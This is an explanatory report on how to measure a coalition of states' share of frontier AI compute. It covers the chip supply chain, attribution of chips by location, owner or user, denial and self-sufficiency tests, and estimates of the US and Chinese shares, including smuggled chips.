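# How to measure whether a coalition of states covers enough of frontier AI computing

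## What a compute coalition is and how AI chips are made

A compute coalition is a group of states that use their authority over AI chips, chip production or AI developers to act together on advanced artificial intelligence. "Compute" means computing power. The members might agree to restrict the training of large AI models, to license the companies that train them, or to pool their hardware to build a model. In each case, someone has to judge whether the group holds enough of the world's compute for the agreement to matter. For example, a ban on large training runs does little if half the suitable chips belong to owners it doesn't cover.

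Whether a coalition covers enough of frontier AI computing depends on whether one counts installed chips or the means of making more. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, includes an estimate from customs records that the United States has taken in 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and China about 10%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. TSMC uses lithography machines from the Netherlands, and most of the memory beside those chips comes from South Korea. The United States is therefore nearly sufficient on its own if one counts installed chips, but it needs at least Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea as partners if one counts the means of making more.

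Proponents of such coalitions have different goals. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, call for a loose network of democracies that would build and govern AI together, an idea that the US government's Pax Silica initiative already pursues for the supply chain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, envision something closer to arms control, in which the United States and China check each other's compliance. They note that concentrating AI chips in a few countries, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. The practical reason to measure a coalition's share is to find out how few governments need to sign.

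### Why governments can count compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and they use computing power in two phases, training and inference. In training, a developer runs vast amounts of data through the network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. Both phases consist of arithmetic, which is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

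*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares compute with data, algorithms and human talent as inputs to AI, and concludes that compute is the easiest of the four to govern. Anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can make another, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip sits in one place and does a finite amount of work per second, and whoever holds it can disconnect everybody else. Chips also have published specifications, so an inspector can add up the computing power of a room full of them, which nobody can do with the talent of researchers. Compute is also easier to govern because very few firms can make AI chips.

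Sastry and colleagues add that large AI sites are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide were above 100 megawatts in 2023. Scher and Thiergart are less confident, because a determined state might conceal a data centre and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller sites, perhaps of 5,000 chips each. They would rather track the chips from the factory onwards. Their approach seems safer for measuring a coalition, because a count that starts from known big sites will miss capacity that someone has deliberately hidden.

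*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium because states that secured uranium could negotiate treaties and limit the spread of weapons, and even rivals shared an interest in keeping it from terrorists. The analogy is loose in one respect, because the world's stock of AI chips multiplies every couple of years, so any figure for a coalition's share of it quickly goes out of date.

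Compute also does not fully determine what AI can do. Better algorithms get more capability from the same hardware, and Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow models, including some military ones, could be dangerous despite needing little compute. Someone who steals a model's weights can also run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. A compute count is therefore a fair guide to who can develop the largest models but a poor guide to who can use existing ones.

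### From design to training run

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images. A current example is the Rubin GPU from the American firm Nvidia, the main processor of the Vera Rubin platform. In May, Nvidia (2026) announced that the platform was moving into full production.

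**Design.** Nvidia's engineers lay out Rubin's circuits with specialised software. According to the think tank MacroPolo, the most important companies in that field are Cadence and Synopsys, both American. The finished design is a file describing 336 billion transistors, split between two pieces of silicon, or dies, as Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* reports. AMD, another American firm, sells competing designs, as does Huawei in China. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, with Broadcom, also American. According to Epoch AI, Google sets the architecture, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Money is the only thing to count at this stage, so only the last of the six measures, value captured at each stage, includes design.

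**Equipment and materials.** A chip factory needs machines to deposit, print, etch and inspect layers of material a few atoms thick. Printing is the most demanding of these jobs, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. According to MacroPolo, each one costs over $150 million and takes 18 months to build. Other toolmakers on *AI Chip Supply Chain*, a map by the campaign group PauseAI, include Applied Materials and KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron and Nikon (Japan), and Zeiss (Germany), which makes ASML's optics. The third measure, market share in chipmaking equipment, applies to this step. Materials also matter but have no measure of their own. Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned market analysis, names Japan as the dominant supplier of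 silicon wafers and of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern.

**Wafer fabrication.** TSMC then builds the circuits layer by layer on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each yield many dies. Wafers for advanced chips are 12 inches across, according to Epoch AI. Rubin uses TSMC's N3P process, which belongs to the 3-nanometre generation, or "node". The number once gave the size of the smallest feature on the chip. It is now only a label, though a smaller number still means a more advanced process. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also run advanced fabs, and China's main contender is SMIC.

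The second measure counts how many wafers such plants can start each month. The count depends on the cutoff, which differs between sources. Sastry and colleagues treat 7 nanometres and below as high-end, while Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers only 3 to 5 nanometres. The same production lines also make processors for phones and laptops, so some of the wafers counted may never be used for AI chips.

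**Memory.** An accelerator sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it. Each Rubin has eight 36-gigabyte stacks of HBM4, the latest kind, for a total of 288 gigabytes. HBM output is the fourth measure. It tracks AI computing more closely than wafers do because hardly anyone buys HBM for another purpose.

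**Advanced packaging.** TSMC next joins the dies and memory into one unit. In its CoWoS process (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Rubin uses a variant called CoWoS-L, according to WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU*. The package also needs a substrate, a base that connects it to the circuit board. In November 2026, Nvidia announced agreements for more substrates with Kinsus of Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea. Besides TSMC, the large packaging and testing firms are ASE in Taiwan, Amkor in the United States and JCET in China.

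None of the six measures counts packaging directly, which is a real gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies CoWoS packaging as the main bottleneck in AI chip production from late 2024 to early 2025, before memory took its place. During those months, a coalition with plenty of wafers and HBM could still have been unable to finish many more accelerators.

These steps also happen at different times. In its component data, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes the logic dies, which do the calculating, about 12 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that the dies are made roughly 16 weeks before shipping. The wafers made in a given quarter are therefore a different batch from the chips finished in that quarter, and the two shouldn't be compared directly.

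**Server assembly.** Accelerators are installed in racks, cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. One Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn assemble the systems. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* also lists Dell, HPE and Supermicro from the United States and Lenovo from China among the suppliers. Park Ji-eun (2026) reports shipments of more than 1,000 racks a month in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, and calculates that this amounts to 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 stacks of HBM4. Only the value measure includes assembly.

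**Data centre.** The racks are installed in buildings with heavy power supply and cooling. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run most of these buildings, using some of the capacity and renting out the rest. The first measure, installed AI compute, applies at this stage. Whose compute it is depends on whether it is assigned by location, owner or user. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) provides data on location, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sorts chips by the company that owns them, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) sorts them by the developer that uses them. Data-centre operators could also help enforce an agreement. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they keep records of their customers' computing, verify their activity, and act against violations.

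**Training run.** Finally, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek in China uses thousands of accelerators together to train a model. The fifth measure counts frontier training runs, those at or near the largest amount of computation then in use. In practice a count needs a fixed threshold, and Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses Epoch AI's threshold of 10²³ FLOP. WhatPSU lists Rubin's top inference speed as 50 petaFLOPS, or 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that speed one GPU would perform 10²³ operations in about 23 days, and a full rack in under eight hours. Real training is slower, because it generally needs more precise arithmetic and never keeps every chip at its peak, but the threshold is still far below the frontier.

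### Stocks, flows and a common unit

Some of these measures describe a stock, which is what exists at a given date, and others a flow, which is what firms produce or sell over a period. For AI chips, a year's flow is unusually large relative to the stock. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that pace, the latest twelve months of production make up about 70% of the stock (1 − 1/3.3 ≈ 0.70). If growth continued at the same rate, a coalition that owned every AI chip but received none of the next year's output would hold only about 30% of the stock a year later.

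The H100-equivalent is a way of adding up unlike chips. Its reference is the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it as follows:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This conversion uses the chips' specifications, and actual performance can differ. In most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Its totals count all the chips that suppliers have delivered, including some that are not yet running and any that owners have retired. Retirements probably matter little because the stock is so young.

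| Measure | What is counted | Unit | Stock or flow | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed AI compute | AI chips in place | H100-equivalents | Stock | Epoch AI; *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Leading-edge fabrication capacity | Wafers that advanced fabs can start | Wafer starts per month | Flow (maximum rate) | Chipmakers' disclosures; Epoch AI |
| Chipmaking equipment market share | Sales of chipmaking machines | Dollars per year | Flow | Toolmakers' accounts |
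| High-bandwidth memory output | HBM made or sold | Stacks, gigabytes or dollars | Flow | Memory makers' accounts; Epoch AI |
| Frontier training runs | Models above a FLOP threshold | Number of models | Flow, or a running total | Our World in Data, from Epoch AI |
| Value captured at each stage | Value added: sales minus the inputs a firm buys | Dollars per year | Flow | Company accounts and trade statistics |

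## How a coalition's share is calculated

Coverage is a simple fraction:

coverage = members' total ÷ world total

If a coalition's members hold 8 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 10 million, coverage is 80%. The residual is 20%, or 2 million H100-equivalents. Estimates for the same country can differ by 20 percentage points or more because analysts disagree about which chips to include in each total, which date to use, and which country each chip belongs to.

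### What belongs in the world total

The world total should include everything that can do the job the coalition cares about, and nothing else. This is easy to get wrong with chip factories. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, which surveys the world's chip factories as of September 2025, groups them by node, and one group runs from 6 nanometres to just under 22. Most of the capacity in that group belongs to memory factories, which generally can't make other kinds of chip. Using this group as the world total for AI processors would mean counting many South Korean factories that will never make them.

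Missing data is a bigger worry, because it usually inflates the coalition's share. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns, in a chart of AI computing clusters, that the Chinese figures include only verified systems and are therefore lower bounds. Suppose a coalition without China has 80 units of compute and analysts find 20 units outside it. The coalition's share appears to be 80%, but if outsiders really have 40 units, it is 67%. A smuggled chip distorts the share more than an uncounted one, because it may still be counted in the members' total when it belongs in the outsiders'. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute, but its main figure for China leaves them out.

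Some errors cancel out when a coalition's share is calculated. If analysts overestimate every state's chips by 20%, for example, the share doesn't change. The share can therefore be more certain than either of the totals used to calculate it, as long as the errors don't fall mainly on members or mainly on non-members.

### Which date, and stock or flow

Both totals must be for the same date. The stock grows 3.3-fold a year, so dividing the members' June total by the world's December total would make a true share of 80% look like 44%.

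A smaller mismatch comes from counting delivered chips that aren't running yet. Sellers may record a sale when a chip reaches a server assembler, and Epoch AI notes that installation can take weeks or months more. At the current growth rate, a two-month lag makes the delivered stock about 22% larger than the running stock.

Coverage of the stock tells a coalition what it could restrict today, while coverage of the flow tells it where that share is heading. At 3.3-fold growth, the link between them is:

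next year's coverage = (this year's coverage + 2.3 × members' share of new chips) ÷ 3.3

A coalition with 80% of the stock but only half of the new chips would see its share fall to 59% within a year. Today's coverage should include only working factories, not those still under construction, because companies sometimes cancel planned factories. The OECD keeps the two separate. Including planned factories would raise US capacity for advanced processors by about three-quarters.

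### Whose chip is it?

An American cloud company might own an Nvidia chip in a Malaysian data centre and rent it to a Chinese developer. Epoch AI notes that US export controls mostly allow Chinese customers to use cloud computing abroad, subject to some screening. The chip could count towards the total for Malaysia, the United States or China, depending on whether the rule attributes chips by location, owner or user.

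| Attribution rule | The chip counts for | Power the rule tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Physical location | Malaysia | Inspecting the site, cutting its electricity, seizing the hardware |
| Owner's headquarters | United States | Licensing, fining or giving orders to the company |
| User | China | Regulating the developer and what it trains |
| Legal control | Whoever could enforce an order, possibly several states | Any of the above, if it would work in practice |

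**Location.** International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory, and only that state can send inspectors there without asking another government. Location is therefore the obvious rule for a coalition that plans to inspect or shut down sites, but it is hard to know where the chips are. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) describes growing interest among US policymakers in technical methods of checking a chip's location, for similar reasons.

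Trade statistics can mislead even when nobody is cheating. The American think tank AEI estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds, but US customs records put the country's share of world chip imports at only about 3%. Presumably most of the other chips it uses arrive inside finished products.

**Headquarters.** A state can also regulate its own companies when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, or 48% when weighted by investment, which the paper uses as a proxy for computing capacity. It also cites an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is on US soil. If American companies run all of that capacity and 48% of the rest, the US share by company nationality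 is about 76% (54 + 0.48 × 46).

That 22-point jump is only a rough guide. The data cover data centres in general, and projects with no identifiable operator made up 36% of the investment. Chinese projects are also probably under-represented, which would inflate the American share.

"Owner" also needs a definition. Richardson and colleagues looked at operators, whereas Epoch AI assigns chips to owners without strict legal criteria and sometimes credits a technology company with hardware that outside investors partly own. Epoch AI's "China" category means companies based in China and doesn't imply Chinese government ownership.

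**User.** Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) points out that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, so a count by user can look very different from a count by owner. For states, the two counts are often the same, because a chip that an American developer rents from an American cloud company counts as American in both. They differ when a developer rents from a company in another country. A count by user is then the best guide to what a country's developers can train, but a poor guide to what that country controls, because the owner can end the lease.

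Analysts also have to avoid mixing the rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips inside China plus others available to it, which is a sensible way to measure what Chinese developers have to work with. But adding its total to a count by location for every other country counts the chip in Malaysia twice, so the shares can sum to more than 100%.

A coalition mainly wants to know what its members legally control, but no dataset measures this directly. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record each country's part in them. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one of them involves activity in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four involve activity in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a company's nationality nor the location of its activity establishes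 government control. Richardson and colleagues add that a legal claim becomes control only if the government can enforce it, the company cooperates and international agreements allow it.

A practical answer is to calculate a range. Suppose that, out of every 100 chips:

- 60 are in member states and have owners from member states
- 25 have owners from member states but are elsewhere
- 5 are in member states but have outside owners
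- 10 have no connection to any member

Coverage is 65% by location and 85% by headquarters. Members have an undisputed hold on only 60%, and some claim on 90%. The range narrows as the coalition grows: if the countries hosting those 25 chips joined, the undisputed share would rise to 85%. European debates about "sovereign" compute contain the same ambiguity. Sastry and colleagues observe that the word can mean located in a country, or both located and owned there. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act deals with this by setting tiers with different standards for ownership and for location, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*

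The same choice arises for factories. A TSMC fab in Arizona is American by location and Taiwanese by headquarters. The OECD classifies factories by location, so one company can appear under several economies.

### Why an average is the wrong way to combine stages

So far there has been one total to divide up. Chip production has several stages, and a coalition can be strong at one and absent from another. Here is an invented world of four states, with each state's share of three stages in percent:

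| State | Fabrication | Equipment | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 45 | 75 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging a coalition's shares of fabrication, equipment and memory gives a score that is hard to interpret. A and B together have 80% of fabrication, 50% of equipment and 20% of memory, which averages 50%. A and C together have 20%, 95% and 95%, which averages 70%, but they could not build 70% of the world's chips with 20% of its fabs.

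Statisticians who build composite indicators, such as national innovation scores, call this problem compensability, meaning that a surplus on one indicator makes up for a deficit on another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) gives the example of two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four social and economic indicators and the other scoring 6 on all four. Both average 6, although life in them would be very different. Caperna (2023) writes in *Aggregation methods* that an arithmetic mean assumes the components are perfect substitutes, which fabs and memory plainly are not.

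Changing the weights doesn't help. According to the handbook, the weights in an average set how much of one indicator is needed to make up for a shortfall in another, so a heavier weight on memory only raises the fab score needed to offset a low memory score. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, penalises imbalance more. It gives the handbook's two countries 2.14 and 6, and the two coalitions 43% and 57%, but the coalition scores still don't correspond to any quantity of chips.

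The handbook also discusses methods that rule out compensation by counting how many indicators favour each candidate. By this count, A+C would win by two stages to one. Counting ignores the size of the shares, so it wouldn't reveal that a coalition had no fabs. A more direct approach is possible for chips, because the way they are made determines how the stages combine.

### The denial and self-sufficiency tests

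Assume that every chip needs fabrication, equipment and memory in fixed proportions, and that the world has no spare capacity at any stage. Output then depends on whichever input runs out first. This gives two limits, both as shares of normal world output:

outsiders' maximum output = their smallest residual at any stage

coalition's maximum output alone = its smallest coverage at any stage

The denial test uses the outsiders' limit, which is the most they could still make if the coalition withheld everything it controls. The self-sufficiency test uses the coalition's own limit, which is the most it could make with only what its members supply.

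If A and B form a coalition, C and D are left with 20% of fabrication, 50% of equipment and 80% of memory. Fabrication is their scarcest input, so they can make at most 20% of normal output. A and B have only 20% of memory, so they can also make at most 20%. If A and C form a coalition instead, B and D have 80% of fabrication but only 5% of equipment and 5% of memory, so they can make at most 5%. A and C have nearly all the equipment and memory but only 20% of fabrication, so they can make at most 20%.

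| Coalition | Average coverage | Outsiders' maximum | Coalition's maximum alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+B | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| A+C | 70% | 5% | 20% |

A+C is much better at stopping others but no better at building for itself, even though it looked stronger at both when judged by the average. This is because a coalition needs only one very strong stage to pass the denial test, but it can't pass the self-sufficiency test if any stage is weak.

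If A and C cut off B and D, and B and D stopped supplying them in return, world output would fall to at most 25% of normal, and A and C would have only the 20% they could make themselves. A threat of denial is therefore believable only if the members care more about stopping the outsiders than about their own supply, or already have enough chips.

### When the limits are too strict

Neither limit should be read as a forecast, especially for the first year or two.

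Every new chip uses up some memory, so a memory embargo limits outsiders' output as soon as their supplies run out. A lithography machine keeps working for years. If A and C stopped selling equipment, B's existing fabs would keep running, though B would lose access to new machines, spare parts and servicing. The 5% equipment limit therefore describes the long run, after the existing machines have worn out. If the coalition had controlled equipment but not memory, outsiders could have kept making close to 80% of normal output for some time.

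An embargo on newly produced chips would not remove the chips that outsiders have already installed, but outsiders would still fall behind if others kept expanding. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

**Stockpiles.** Suppose B and D had stored half a year of the world's memory output before the embargo. In the first year they could make up to 55% of normal output, using 5% from current production and 50% from storage. In the second year they would be back at 5%. Finished chips are even better to store, because they need no further inputs. The think tank IFP reports that Nvidia had built about 250,000 H200 chips for Chinese customers by early March 2026, when it reportedly paused production to wait for Beijing's approval. Epoch AI's main ownership figures leave out such unsold stock, so a denial test based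 on them would not count it.

**Substitution and spare capacity.** The proportions aren't really fixed. In its component data, Epoch AI notes that two accelerators can need very different amounts of memory, packaging and advanced logic. If outsiders designed a chip with half the usual memory, their 5% of world memory would support 10% of the usual number of chips, each probably slower. Spare capacity has a similar effect. If memory makers normally ran at half speed, outsiders could double output from the factories they had. A more careful version of the denial test therefore uses quantities:

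outsiders' maximum output = the smallest value, over all inputs, of (quantity they can get ÷ quantity each chip needs)

Substitution also has limits. The OECD says a fab needs EUV lithography to make chips at nodes of 5 nanometres and below, and only one company sells the machines. Outsiders could build their own factories and tools, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says new manufacturing capacity takes years. Huawei is an example of how the weakest stage limits output. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

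A small leak matters more when the limit is stricter. If outsiders can make only 5% of normal output, smuggling in finished chips equal to another 5% doubles their supply.

### The removal test

A coalition that works only while every member stays is fragile. The removal test takes out one member at a time and recalculates. On a single measure this is easy, because coverage falls by exactly the share of the member that leaves. Once several stages matter, the loss can be much larger than that, or nothing at all. Here is the result for a coalition of A, B and C, assuming that whoever leaves joins D and shares its supplies:

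| Members | Average coverage | Outsiders' maximum | Coalition's maximum alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 93% | 5% | 90% |
| A leaves | 67% | 20% | 45% |
| B leaves | 70% | 5% | 20% |
| C leaves | 50% | 20% | 20% |

B's departure makes no difference to the denial test, because B has no equipment or memory to offer D. But the coalition's own output falls from 90% to 20%, because B has most of the world's fabs. The members could therefore manage without B if they want to restrict outsiders, but if they want to build AI together, B can ask for almost anything in return for staying. The average falls less when B leaves than when A leaves, although A's exit does far less damage to the coalition's ability to build.

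The result also depends on what a departing member does after it leaves, and on the attribution rule. If B left but kept selling to everyone, A and C could still buy its wafers and would lose only the guarantee of supply. If Malaysia left a coalition that still included the United States, the American-owned chip in the Malaysian data centre would drop out of a count by location but stay in a count by headquarters. The coalition would still control the chip only if its American owner could switch it off against Malaysia's orders.

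## Installed AI compute

The AI chips that developers can use now are those already installed in data centres, so a coalition that wants to restrict training in the near future should first measure its share of these. Nobody keeps a register of them, so every national share is an estimate. Epoch AI has published three estimates for China: about 15%, about 10% and just over 5%. Its two estimates for the United States, about 75% and 72%, are much closer together.

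### Counting the world's chips

The world total comes from sales. You, Somala and Edelman, in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, describe a dataset of shipments from the major chip designers. For Nvidia, Epoch AI works from the company's quarterly revenue: it estimates how much came from each chip model and uses the model's price to get the number sold. It then converts that number into H100-equivalents. Here are some of the results for the first quarter of 2024, from Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*:

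| Chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 551,000 | 1 | 551,000 |
| Google TPU v5e | 416,000 | 0.20 | 83,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 139,000 | 0.15 | 21,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 100,000 | 0.35 | 35,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 34,000 | 1.32 | 46,000 |

Google received about three-quarters as many TPU v5e chips as Nvidia sold H100s and H200s, but the TPUs added only 15% as much computing power. A count of chips would not show this difference.

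Some of these estimates are much more reliable than others. The 90% range for Nvidia's H100 and H200 is 467,000 to 647,000 chips. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and warns against taking its Huawei ranges too literally. It considers its figures for Amazon's older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips more speculative, but is relatively confident that Amazon received more than 2 million of the newer Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025. An error in the Huawei estimates distorts national shares more than an error in the Nvidia estimates, because most Huawei chips stay in China, so the error falls mostly on one country's total.

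Adding up quarterly chip sales gives the world stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. In April, Epoch AI estimated that Google had about 5 million, or roughly 25% of the total, which implies a stock of about 20 million. Stanford HAI's figure for the end of 2025 is 17.1 million. The calculations below use 17 to 20 million.

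Sales figures don't reveal where the chips went. Epoch AI has tried three ways of finding out.

### A catalogue of known clusters

A cluster is a group of AI chips wired together so they can work on one job. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists 500 clusters from 2019 to 2025. For each one, it records the type and number of chips, the country, the owner, any known users and the date it started operating. It also grades the certainty of the evidence and flags possible duplicates, since one system may extend or replace another. Adding up the computing power of the clusters located in each country gives that country's share.

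In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of total installed AI compute and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in conventional supercomputing, had marginal shares. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart based on Epoch AI and Federal Reserve data, puts the EU's share at less than 5% and the combined share of all remaining countries at 5%.

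Every entry in the catalogue is a place an inspector could visit, but the catalogue contains only what its compilers could find. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that Nvidia had sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024, so accounting for those two models alone would take 18 entries the size of Colossus.

The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. That is right for the amount of Chinese compute but not for China's 15% share, because the catalogue also omits American chips, probably many more than Chinese ones. If it omits a larger fraction of American chips than of Chinese ones, 15% is too high.

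Newer data on individual sites also suggest that China's share is small. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's list of the largest sites operating or under construction had more than 60 entries in July 2026, three of them in China. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

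### Customs and production records

The second method uses customs records to track chips from Taiwan to the countries that import them. This works because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* explains (何, 2026). Epoch AI adds the chips that China makes for itself, which may never cross a border.

By this method, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and about 18% elsewhere. The American share is rising, with 78% of new compute going to the United States in the first half of 2026. Based on recent growth rates, chips from those six months probably make up about 40% of the total, which would put the American share at about 68% at the end of 2025.

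China has 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power. This gap has been attributed to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chip models. The effect can be large. In 2024, Nvidia sold about 963,000 H20s, a slower model designed for China, and 2.67 million H100s and H200s. The H20s were 26% of these chips but only 5% of their computing power.

AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) points out that UN statistics treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong on its way to Shenzhen can count as an export twice. Analysts who don't subtract these re-exports will overstate how many chips arrived. Customs data can also be wrong because smugglers have reason to misdescribe their cargo.

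### Company accounts

The third method assigns chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI starts with total sales and divides them among large buyers, using financial reports, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own research on large data centres. It treats all buyers in mainland China as one category.

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. The total share of companies headquartered in the United States must be higher, because companies such as xAI and CoreWeave are also American. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies. The Chinese share has fallen, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as Chinese companies' main source of computing power, at least by the chips' rated performance.

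This method works best for companies that publish detailed accounts. It gives little information about where the hardware is, and it leaves out smuggled chips because no company reports owning them.

### Why China's share varies

| Method | Date | Chips assigned by | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters | May 2025 | Location | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
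| Customs and production | 2022 to mid-2026 | Location | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Company accounts | End of 2025 | Owner's headquarters | Over 71% | Just over 5% | Under 24% |

The first two methods both assign chips by location, so the attribution rule can't explain the drop from 15% to 10%. The difference in dates could explain all of it. The world's stock roughly tripled between May 2025 and mid-2026, so China's share would have fallen from 15% to 10% if it had received 7% or 8% of the new chips. This is plausible because Nvidia paused its official exports to China during that period. But gaps in the catalogue could also have caused the drop. Only a customs estimate for May 2025 would show how much each cause contributed.

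Smuggling is a better explanation for the gap between the second and third methods' figures for China than their attribution rules or dates. The second method attributes compute by location and the third by ownership, but this probably matters little for China. Foreign companies are unlikely to own much AI hardware there, and any chips that Chinese companies own abroad would raise the Chinese share by ownership. The dates don't explain much either, since the Chinese share has been falling and the lower figure is the earlier one.

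### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It counts only chips and servers that physically entered the country. Its evidence on chips diverted from other countries comes mainly from public indictments and journalism, and it uses a model to estimate the total. Prosecutors and journalists presumably see only part of the trade, so Epoch AI has to allow for undiscovered cases, which helps explain the wide range.

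Epoch AI's median is somewhat higher than the estimates from CNAS and ChinaTalk, but well within their ranges. Tavenner cites more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. This count would match Epoch AI's median if the average smuggled chip were equivalent to about 1.5 H100s, which is plausible for a mix of H100s and newer models.

Trade records provide a partial check on the median estimate. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian records and finds the $3.2 billion gap in server shipments described earlier. At $25,000 per H100, the price Epoch AI uses in its sales data, that would buy at most 128,000 H100s, and fewer after subtracting the cost of the rest of the server. Because Malaysia is only one route, this result is compatible with the median estimate but far from enough to confirm it.

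The world total already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them. Counting the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents as China's adds 3 or 4 percentage points to its share and lowers other countries' combined share by the same amount. China's share by ownership rises from just over 5% to about 9%. It would be about 7% with the low estimate of smuggling and about 14% with the high one.

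Smuggling could therefore explain most of the gap between the ownership figure and the customs figure, if customs records include the smuggled chips. They probably include some, since China recorded many server imports from Malaysia that Malaysia did not record as exports. A coalition should use about 10% as its working figure for compute inside China and check that its plans would still work at 14%.

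### Chips rented abroad

These shares exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's AI compute by over 60%. That increase would raise China's share, measured by ownership, from just over 5% to just over 8%. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips would bring it to about 12%.

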